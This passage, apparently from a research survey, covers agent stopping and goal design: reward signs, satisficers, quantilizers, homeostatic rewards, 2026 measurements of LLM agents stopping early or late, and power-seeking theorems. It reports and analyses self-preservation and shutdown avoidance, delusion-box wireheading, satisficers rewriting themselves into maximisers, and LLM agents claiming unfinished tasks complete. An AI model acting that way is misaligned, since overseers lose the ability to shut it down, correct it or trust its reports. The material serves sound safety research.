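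A simple example has two places, A and B. The agent starts at A and can stay there for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it gets −1 at every later step. If the task ends after ten steps, the best policy is to stay at A for nine steps and jump on the tenth, when there are no later steps to bring penalties. If the task never ends and the discount factor γ is 0.9, jumping is worth 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent does better by staying at A, which is worth 0.

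Something similar happened in Pardo and colleagues' experiments with a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. When the agent could observe how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, gaining some extra distance. They call this a "photo finish". This behaviour is right for a race, but not for a robot that will have to keep hopping.

When the time limit is only a convenience for training, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends treating it as an interruption. If an episode stops at time T, the learning algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state to the rewards received, as though the task were going to continue. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

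The two ways of treating a time limit can also lead an agent to different targets. In a small grid world, one corner was worth 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that treated the limit as part of the task and knew the remaining time went to the nearest corner it could reach in time, or stayed put if it could reach neither. An agent that treated the limit as an interruption headed for the corner worth 50. The standard agent, which did not know the remaining time, always set off for the nearest corner, even when it could not get there in time.

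An engineer who gives an agent a deadline so that it will stop should ask what state the agent will leave behind. A robot whose goal is to have a tank full at noon might run its pump so hard that the pump burns out a minute later.

### Rewards that prolong a task or end it

The absorbing state at the end of a task usually has a reward of 0. For a reward-sum agent that can end its own task, ending it is then the worst outcome if every other reward is positive and the best if every other reward is negative.

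Suppose the tank robot has an extra action, "quit", which ends the task. The owner starts with a reward of 1 for a full step and 0 for an empty one, and then subtracts the same amount from both:

| Reward for a full step | Reward for an empty step | Value of staying, from an empty tank | Value of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 9.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | about 4.89 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | about −0.11 | 0 |

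In the last row, the robot quits without trying to fill the tank. As with rescaling, the owner could have prevented this by changing the reward in the absorbing state by the same amount as the other rewards. A designer who uses a penalty for each step to make an agent hurry must ensure that the agent cannot end the task by failing.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They show that dying is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even though the agent's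 model contains no such state.

A version of the agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose it gives equal credence to two theories, one that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death and another that there is no risk. Under the first theory, it has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. If it does survive them, its credence in that theory falls from 50 to about 26 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes tends to zero, even if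 the path is dangerous. An agent with positive rewards could thus avoid death whenever it recognises the danger and still become less cautious the longer it survives.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent that became capable enough to shut itself down would do so. They acknowledge that a self-destructive agent is itself a risk. A practical objection is that the agent may quit before it does any work, as the robot in the last row of the tank example does.

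The sign of the reward also causes problems for much simpler learning systems. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a reward for actions that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that one common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative. Earlier methods implicitly gave a reward of 0 once the task had ended.

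Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first once before continuing to the goal. Using the always-positive formula, they calculate rewards of about 0.30 for the expert's first move and 0.48 for its second, with almost nothing for the move back. At γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the direct route and about 1.06 for the route with the loop. The agent gets more reward by delaying the goal, although the expert never did so.

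Even a perfect classifier would not solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers one that gives a fixed reward R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. In the same small world, an agent that takes the direct route earns about 2R, while one that goes back and forth between the two ordinary states forever earns about 50R.

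Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to touch a block or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward, the arm failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The same formula worked suspiciously well on a hopping task, where staying upright matters. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score with an untrained classifier that gave every action the same positive reward. It had seen no demonstrations, so its success came from the bonus for staying alive.

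Rewards with a negative bias caused the opposite problem. Another popular formula gave mostly negative rewards early in training, because the classifier could easily recognise an untrained agent. Agents commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. To remedy both problems, the researchers marked the absorbing state as a separate state and learned a reward for it. If the expert finishes the task, the agent then earns a reward for being finished too, so it no longer loses reward by stopping. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks.

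### Success as the agent observes it

Bostrom's AI keeps checking because its goal is about paperclips, and its evidence about them might be wrong. If its goal were only about its own observations, it would have no such doubt. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has this second kind of goal, which it achieves when its observations match a certain pattern.

The disadvantage is that the agent might produce those observations without doing the task. Ring and Orseau give their agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to achieve properly, but three faked observations would also satisfy it. By their argument, the goal-seeking agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above 2⁻⁷, or one in 128, to the box being real, if not sooner. A reinforcement learning agent also uses the box, to set its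 own reward to the maximum.

The two agents have different needs after that. The reinforcement learning agent gets its reward at every step, so it must keep the box running and stay able to use it. In a second version of the model, the environment can rewrite an agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where the program either stays as it is or becomes a simple one that always gets a reward of 0. The reinforcement learning agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program.

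They find the goal-seeking agent's case less clear. It might look for a safe place and use the box there, or pursue the goal in the real world. It might choose the box if pursuing the goal is dangerous. They nevertheless conclude that both agents become "mere survival agents". This seems too strong for an agent that can achieve its goal only once, because its survival is worth nothing to it after it has done so.

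### Language-model agents that stop late or early

AI agents built on language models work in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 widely used agent frameworks end this loop. In several, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the run ends when the model produces an answer without calling a tool. Others give the model a special action for declaring that it has finished. Limits on the number of steps end runs that haven't already stopped.

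Under these rules, the model ends the run, and the framework does not check whether the world is in the target state. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) points out that a model can easily output "DONE" whether or not the work is complete. It proposes a program that checks the model's claim of completion against a record of the run, and tests this program on 48 tasks with eight kinds of faulty ending.

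Several studies from 2026 measure when agents actually stop. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, studied agents that fix faults in software. They saved the agent's changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, the agents typically went on working well after they had fixed the fault:

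| Model | Step of the first correct fix (median) | Further steps (median) | Share of the run after the fix (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

In the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed in detail, about half to two thirds of the agents' further steps were checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest were file reads. This looks like a mild version of the cauldron problem, but the agents in these successful runs stopped by themselves, usually within a few dozen steps.

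In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent kept working, broke the fix and submitted a faulty version. Stopping at the first correct fix would have avoided this, but the agent doesn't have access to the tests that define one. It would have to stop at the first fix that *looks* correct, which could be worse. In 18 to 62 per cent of the same runs, the agent's first edit was wrong and further work corrected it. In every setting with both figures, further work after the first edit corrected many more runs than it spoiled. Some of those agents probably already had evidence that their first edit had failed, so we can't credit all of the corrections to checking.

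Agents may stop too early when the task is to get the highest score they can. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed long runs on two benchmarks, AutoLab for research engineering and FrontierSWE for software. Both keep the agent's best score, so trying again cannot lower it. Yet 66 per cent of AutoLab runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, 77 per cent of runs ended before the deadline.

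Agents that stopped early still had improvements left to make. Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even though only 26 to 30 per cent of these last submissions improved on their best score. On AutoLab, 87 per cent of the agents that stopped on their own claimed in their final message that the task was complete, and only 3 per cent mentioned the time. In about nine runs out of ten, the agent never checked the time.

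*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An agent based on Qwen3.7-max had a research project. After about 65 seconds, it had written down a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction, although it hadn't written any code for the experiment. In effect, the agent treated an intermediate goal as the final one.

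Fixing a fault is an achievement goal, but the agents kept working after they had done it. Maximising a score has no natural end short of the highest possible score, but the agents declared that task complete. If the form of the goal determined when these agents stop, we would expect the opposite pattern. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits a simpler explanation, that the models have learned a routine of doing some work, checking it and handing it in, and follow it for both kinds of task.

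Zheng and colleagues worked out when an agent with a score to maximise should stop. Their model compares the cost of another step with the chance of an improvement multiplied by its expected size. With a 10 per cent chance of gaining 14 points, another step is worth taking if it costs less than 1.4 points. A long stretch without progress made an improvement in the next step less likely but not smaller. The size depended on how far the run was behind the scores that other runs had reached on the same task.

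They tested this by replaying the recorded runs under different rules. One rule estimated the room for improvement from other models' scores and stopped the run when little was left. For the same average working time, it beat the best simple rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. Basing the same rule on the time since the last improvement gave less than half of that gain. Starting a fresh run whenever the agent quit, within the original time limit, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE compared with a single run.

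## Stopping at good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a model of how people choose when they lack the time and information to find the best option. They decide what would satisfy them, look at options one after another, and take the first that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, may settle on an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. The seller's standard tends to rise if acceptable offers come easily and to fall if they are rare. In a 1956 paper Simon called this *satisficing* and described a simple organism that only has to find food often enough to survive.

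Simon used satisficing to explain how limited minds make decisions. AI safety researchers took up the idea because they hoped that an agent that stops at a good enough result would have less reason to take extreme measures. Whether it would depends on the agent's exact decision rule, and people have used "satisficing" for at least four different rules.

### Four designs that share the name

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and nine would be enough. It can choose between two gambles. Gamble A gives a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips and otherwise none. Gamble B gives a 60 per cent chance of twelve and otherwise eight.

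| Design | What the agent looks at | Gamble A | Gamble B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility satisficer | Expected paperclips, which must be at least 9 | 9 | 10.4 | either |
| Capped maximiser | Expected paperclips, ignoring any above 9 | 8.1 | 8.6 | B |
| Chance maximiser | Probability of at least 9 paperclips | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Exact-value agent | Expected paperclips, which must equal 9 | 9 | 10.4 | A |

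The capped maximiser prefers B because B never falls far short of nine paperclips. The chance maximiser prefers A because it values eight paperclips no more than none. The exact-value agent also chooses A, but only because A's expected number of paperclips is exactly nine. If A's prize were eleven paperclips, the expected number would be 9.9. The chance maximiser would still choose A, but the exact-value agent would have to choose A with probability 10/11 and otherwise make nothing, to keep the expected number at nine.

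The capped maximiser and the chance maximiser are ordinary maximisers with unusual utility functions, so they can have the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip AI to keep checking finished work. The expected-utility satisficer can stop, but it also accepts some gambles that would almost certainly leave it with nothing. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which would satisfy this agent because the expected number is ten.

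A satisficer's rule also doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. A maximiser rarely finds two options exactly equal, but a satisficer with a low threshold will often have many acceptable options, some of which may be dangerous. Another commenter points out that a simple way to get enough of something is often to build a machine that gathers as much as possible. That machine may keep gathering after the satisficer's threshold is met.

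### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong argues that an expected-utility satisficer that can change its own program has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If U is the agent's utility, then in general

E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U),

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (An exception is a world where others punish maximisers.) If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would meet its threshold, it could instead become a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their programming very reliably rules this out.

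The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer whenever remaining a satisficer is. It doesn't show that the satisficer would prefer to change. That requires a case where remaining a satisficer fails to meet the threshold, and a commenter called BruceyB supplied one.

Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, her prospects are:

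- remaining a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- becoming a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself.

Choosing at random whether to accept the nine would not be enough, because if she refused them with probability p, her expected total would be 8.5 + p/2, which reaches 9 only when p = 1. A binding promise to refuse the first prize would be enough, so she doesn't need to become a maximiser in general.

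Several commenters also pointed out that a satisficer would refuse the nine paperclips without rewriting anything if it chose a whole policy in advance and stuck to it, as agents do in *updateless decision theory*. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. A commenter replied that it would still differ from a maximiser whenever several policies met the threshold. In the game show only one policy does, because Sally's threshold equals the best result she can get. With a threshold of 8.5, she could remain as she was. The case therefore gives most reason to worry about satisficers with demanding thresholds.

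### Putting the threshold inside the utility function

One commenter objected that Armstrong had built the result into his definition, because his satisficer has the same utility function as a maximiser, plus a threshold outside that function. The commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. If the agent really is satisfied with nine paperclips, its utility function should stop rising at nine, so it would gain nothing by becoming a maximiser.

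This works for Sally only if the cap applies to the paperclips themselves. Ten paperclips then count as nine, and both her strategies are worth 8.5. The commenter's formula instead caps the *expected* number of paperclips. Before the toss, becoming a maximiser would raise that number from 8.5 to 9, so she would still have a reason to do it.

Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was about words. By his definition, satisficers tend to become maximisers, while by the commenter's they are maximisers from the start. That seems right, but the difference matters to a designer, because a satisficer that has turned into a maximiser has a reason to aim for a thousand paperclips and a capped maximiser does not.

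The commenter also suggested adding an upper limit, so that utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. In a 2017 post, Armstrong argued that such agents, which he called doubly bounded satisficers, do not generally turn into maximisers. His argument also covers agents that maximise a function of expected utility that rises in some places and falls in others.

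Suppose the agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11, but can make only none or twenty. It can meet its goal by tossing a coin to decide, which gives an expected number of ten. As with the agent that wanted five wins from its two levers, no utility function over paperclips can rank the coin toss above both options. A paperclip maximiser would make twenty, so the agent has a reason not to become one.

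The same example shows a weakness of the design. The agent meets its goal on average, but it is certain to make either far too few paperclips or far too many.

### Aiming at an exact total

SatisfIA is a research project on AI agents that do not maximise. It starts with the goal of making the expected sum of some measured quantity over an episode equal a given value, called the *aspiration*. This sum resembles an undiscounted return, except that a higher sum isn't assumed to be better.

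From any state, the agent can calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, using one Bellman equation that minimises and another that maximises. It can also achieve any expected total in between, most simply by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising for the whole episode. SatisfIA warns that this would be catastrophic. An agent told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

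The project's own algorithm makes smaller adjustments at every step:

1. For each action, the agent finds the range of expected totals that would still be possible after taking it, and picks the value in that range closest to the aspiration.
2. It selects one action whose value is no higher than the aspiration and one whose value is no lower.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration.
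4. When it sees which state results, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's range, and starts again.

If an action's value equals the aspiration, the agent can simply take that action.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent at home wants apples and can buy one or two packs of three at a market. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3; otherwise, the agent returns home without apples.

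| Action | Range of expected apples |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 |

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. This is a quarter of the way along the range for public transport, 2 to 4, so the agent can take the bus. If it reaches the market, its new aspiration is also a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It therefore buys one pack with probability 0.75 and two with probability 0.25. The expected total is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The agent aims for more than 2.5 at the market to make up for the times when the bus doesn't get there.

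The agent could also walk with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. The value closest to 2.5 in the range for walking is 3, so it would buy one pack whenever it walked, and the expected total would again be 2.5. The variance would be 1.25 instead of 4.25, and the agent would never bring home six apples.

A maximiser usually has only one best policy, or a few that are nearly the same, whereas many policies can meet an aspiration. An agent with an aspiration can use this freedom to act more safely. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, suggest several criteria for choosing a policy, such as avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, or staying close to a default policy learned from watching people. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since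 that optimisation can also have unintended consequences. Instead, they use the measures to make some actions more likely than others.

Dima and colleagues also extend the method to several quantities. For example, the goal could be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An ordinary satisficing goal, "an expected total of at least e", is a special case with one quantity and no upper limit below the best possible total. Even with this goal, the agent's range of acceptable totals can narrow as it acts, until the top of the range is below the maximum. The agent therefore avoids maximising in more situations than a plain satisficer would.

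The proof that the algorithm meets its aspiration assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, and that each episode is finite and never returns to an earlier state. SatisfIA also requires programmers to write the decision rule by hand instead of having a single large neural network learn the whole policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply to agents built on language models. The guarantee also covers only the average over many runs, so the agent needs the additional criteria to avoid a run that goes badly wrong.

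### Choosing at random from the better options

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, which doesn't need a threshold for the total. It starts from a *base distribution* over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

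This gives a limit on harm. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, and the other actions drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may get less.) So for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions a person might take would lead to a disaster. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster with a probability of at most one in 100, even if the disastrous actions have the highest scores, in which case a maximiser would certainly cause one. The limit also applies to harms the designers never thought of, because calculating it doesn't require a list of possible harms.

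A lower q improves the expected result but weakens the limit. The limit also depends on the base distribution, so if people often do something harmful in the situation, the quantilizer may too. Long tasks weaken the limit further. If the agent chooses separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can grow by a factor of ten at each step, or ten billion overall. Choosing a whole policy at once keeps the factor at ten. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so, as SatisfIA points out, a simple search through all of them soon becomes impractical.

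### Rewards for returning to a set point

Many of an animal's goals are set points, such as those for body temperature, water and blood sugar, and going far above one is as dangerous as falling far below it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, connect these goals to reward. They define the animal's *drive* as its distance from the set point, and its reward as the reduction in drive. They prove that an animal seeking this reward also keeps its body stable.

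The proof depends on discounting. Let d₀ be the drive at the start, d₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …
= d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The animal can't change d₀, so if γ is less than 1, maximising the return is the same as minimising the discounted sum of all later drives. If γ equals 1, that sum is multiplied by zero. The return over n steps is then d₀ − dₙ, so only the final drive matters.

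Suppose a cold animal is 4 degrees below its set point. It can warm up in one step, or stay cold for two more steps and warm up on the third. Without discounting, the reward is 4 either way. With γ = 0.9, warming up at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. Discounting also removes any benefit from going hungry just to enjoy a meal. An animal that lets its drive rise from 0 to 4 and then brings it back down gets −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4. Without discounting, it would break even.

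*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves the same result for continuous time, where the accumulated drive is multiplied by ln γ. This factor is negative when 0 < γ < 1 and zero when γ = 1.

This reward is almost the same as the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, which reward progress without changing the goal. With a potential of minus the drive, their formula would give d₀ − γd₁ for the first step instead of d₀ − d₁. All the later terms would then cancel, leaving a return of d₀ whatever the animal did. Without that γ, the return depends on what the animal does, so the reward sets a goal of its own instead of helping the animal reach some other goal.

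A homeostatic agent also avoids the gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, because it minimises the average *distance* between the result and its set point. SatisfIA's basic goal, by contrast, concerns the distance between the *average* result and the target. If the set point is 10, a coin toss between 0 and 20 averages 10, but each result is 10 away from the set point.

Planning is harder if the set point applies to an accumulated total, as when an agent has to make up a deficit without overshooting. The agent then needs to know how widely returns vary, as well as their expected value. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles this by using the whole distribution of returns. The method works for tasks of fixed length. For endless discounted tasks, it works if the penalty is the distance from the set point, not the squared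 distance, and if the remaining gap grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step.

A homeostatic agent still maximises, even though it doesn't seek ever more of any quantity, because it seeks the smallest possible deviation from its set point. Designers can relax this by not penalising deviations within a chosen band around the set point.

### Language models with bounded goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could pursue bounded goals over many steps. Pihlakas's earlier tests on similar themes, in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), were set in grid worlds, but the new ones used only numbers. At each step the model saw the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each completed ten runs of 100 steps in every test.

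In the simplest homeostatic test, each of the two models chose how much to eat to keep one bodily variable near its target, while random changes pushed the variable up and down. The model got 1 point for each unit it ate. Whenever the variable was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance, including the first 10. Both models did well.

They did much worse when there were two such variables, A and B, even though the variables didn't affect each other. In another test, the model divided up to ten units per step between two goals. Each further unit for a goal earned less than the one before, and there was a penalty for letting the two totals drift apart. Some runs also included a hint that balancing the totals was beneficial. The published excerpts include these runs:

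| Test | Model | What happened | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bodily variables | GPT-4o mini | Managed both for about 40 steps, then kept overfeeding B | B 227 above target |
| Two bodily variables | GPT-4o mini | Ate more and more for B, up to 325 units in one step | B 10,978 above target |
| Two goals, no hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gave all ten units to A from step 11 | totals of 1,076 and 154 |
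| Two goals, with hint | GPT-4o mini | Gave all ten units to B from step 6 | totals of 125 and 1,105 |
| Two goals, with hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Slightly favoured A throughout | totals of 659 and 571 |

These choices were bad even by the rewards the models were offered. When GPT-4o mini ate 325 units in one step, it earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for going so far above the target. On its last step without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku earned about 0.9 points by giving ten units to A. Giving them to B would have earned about 6.3 points and reduced the penalty for imbalance.

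In a fourth test, the models harvested a crop that regrew faster when they left more of it. GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run it settled into a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units while the crop stayed at its maximum of 20, although the crop would still have grown back fully if it had taken 5 every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs but no overall scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures, because the failures began at different steps and favoured A in some runs and B in others. That is a good reason to look at individual runs, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Without that count, the excerpts show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

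The researchers say that the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on maximising when a task goes on long enough. Another is that models increasingly copy their own recent answers. The second fits some of the logs better. In the run with the largest overshoot, GPT-4o mini's portions for B went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, which is an easy sequence to continue. Copying could also explain the harvesting cycle, but a drive to maximise could not, because the model took less than it could have.

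The test's format may also have encouraged copying. The models had to answer with numbers alone, so they couldn't reason in writing before choosing, and they had up to 99 earlier answers in the history to imitate. The instructions also told them to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have drawn their attention to the points for eating. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest repeating the tests with the rewards hidden. If a model that saw only the state of its two variables still ate five units more each time, the points for eating could not be the reason.

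## Which subgoals each kind of goal encourages

A bounded goal limits the things an agent seeks for their own sake, but the agent may still pursue other things because they help it reach that goal. This kind of reason is called an *instrumental incentive*. Agents with quite different goals could all use electricity, money or more time. If nearly every goal gives an agent reason to pursue these things, we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goal.

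Steve Omohundro put forward an early version of this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012, as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom's thesis is that some things make an agent's "goal being realized" more likely across many different goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney lists the usual candidates, including self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, and keeping options open. Many if not all of these count as forms of power.

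### Survival and resources under each formalism

The phrase "goal being realized" suits a target state better than a sum of rewards, and the two can give an agent different incentives. Consider what the tank robot would lose if the operator switched it off, with γ = 0.9:

| Robot's goal | Loss if the tank is empty | Loss if the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank once | everything (0.99 of 0.99) | nothing |
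| Reward for every full step | everything (9.89 of 9.89) | about half (5.26 of 10) |

While the tank is empty, both robots have the strongest possible reason to stay on. Once it is full, only the reward-sum robot still has a reason to stay on, because a full tank that nobody tops up will earn only about 4.74 more reward before it drains. The robot has the same reason at every later step.

A robot with a maintenance goal also has a lasting reason to survive, even though its goal is a target state. This incentive ends only if the robot has an achievement goal and is sure that it has succeeded.

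For resources, the discount factor matters as well. Suppose the tank leaks so badly that it is full only while a pump is running. One pump in ten is faulty, in which case the robot replaces it at once. A good pump runs for ten steps and then wears out. Each extra pump brings the following benefit:

| Pump | Fill once: added probability of success | Full steps, γ = 0.9 | Full steps, γ = 0.99 | Full steps, no discounting |
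|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 2nd | 0.09 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 3rd | 0.009 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 10th | less than a billionth | 0.002 | 3.8 | 9 |

The achievement robot soon has no reason to get more pumps, at least if they cost anything. Without discounting, the reward-sum robot gains as much from the tenth pump as from the first. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the tenth is still worth almost half as much as the first.

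Even without discounting, the reward-sum robot never needs two pumps running at once, because a tank can't be more than full. It needs extra pumps only to keep the tank full for longer. If its reward were the number of full tanks in the world, it could also use more pumps at once. An agent therefore has unlimited use for resources only if its task never ends or its reward has no upper limit, and some reward-sum goals meet neither condition.

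Conversely, a one-off goal can require enormous resources if it is hard enough. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions a thought experiment by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an agent turns the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That is an achievement goal, so the agent would be finished once it had the proof.

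### Counting goals by reshuffling rewards

These examples start from a known goal. Turner and colleagues asked what we can predict about an optimal agent when we don't know its goal. They fixed the environment, went through the possible reward functions, and counted how many made each action optimal.

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrated the method with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possibilities:

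| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Survival is best in four cases out of six. More generally, whenever a reward function makes death best, exchanging the values of death and the cherry makes survival best. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so among the reshuffled versions of any reward function, survival is best at least as often as death. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for finite MDPs in which the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another.

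The main result about shutdown in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is that agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. Shutdown is one of these states, and an agent that enters it can't reach the others, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. The argument doesn't depend on anything else about shutdown, so a robot that can idle anywhere in a room also tends not to settle on any given spot. Optimal policies also tend not to break a vase immediately, because the robot can't put it back together. This suggests that keeping options open is sometimes what we would want.

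Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the highest return the agent can get from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

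More options help only an agent that looks ahead. At γ = 0, an agent compares only immediate rewards, so it has no reason to prefer a room with many exits to a cupboard. An experiment showed a similar effect in chess programs that scored positions at random. Programs that searched more moves ahead consistently beat those that searched fewer. The deeper searches led to positions with many legal moves, because the highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Having many legal moves is also an advantage in real chess.

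### One target state or a reward for every state

Turner also gives an example that lets us compare kinds of goal directly. An agent looks at a screen with four pixels, each black or white, and flips one of them at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the screen. The final screen lasts forever, so the agent's average reward depends only on that screen.

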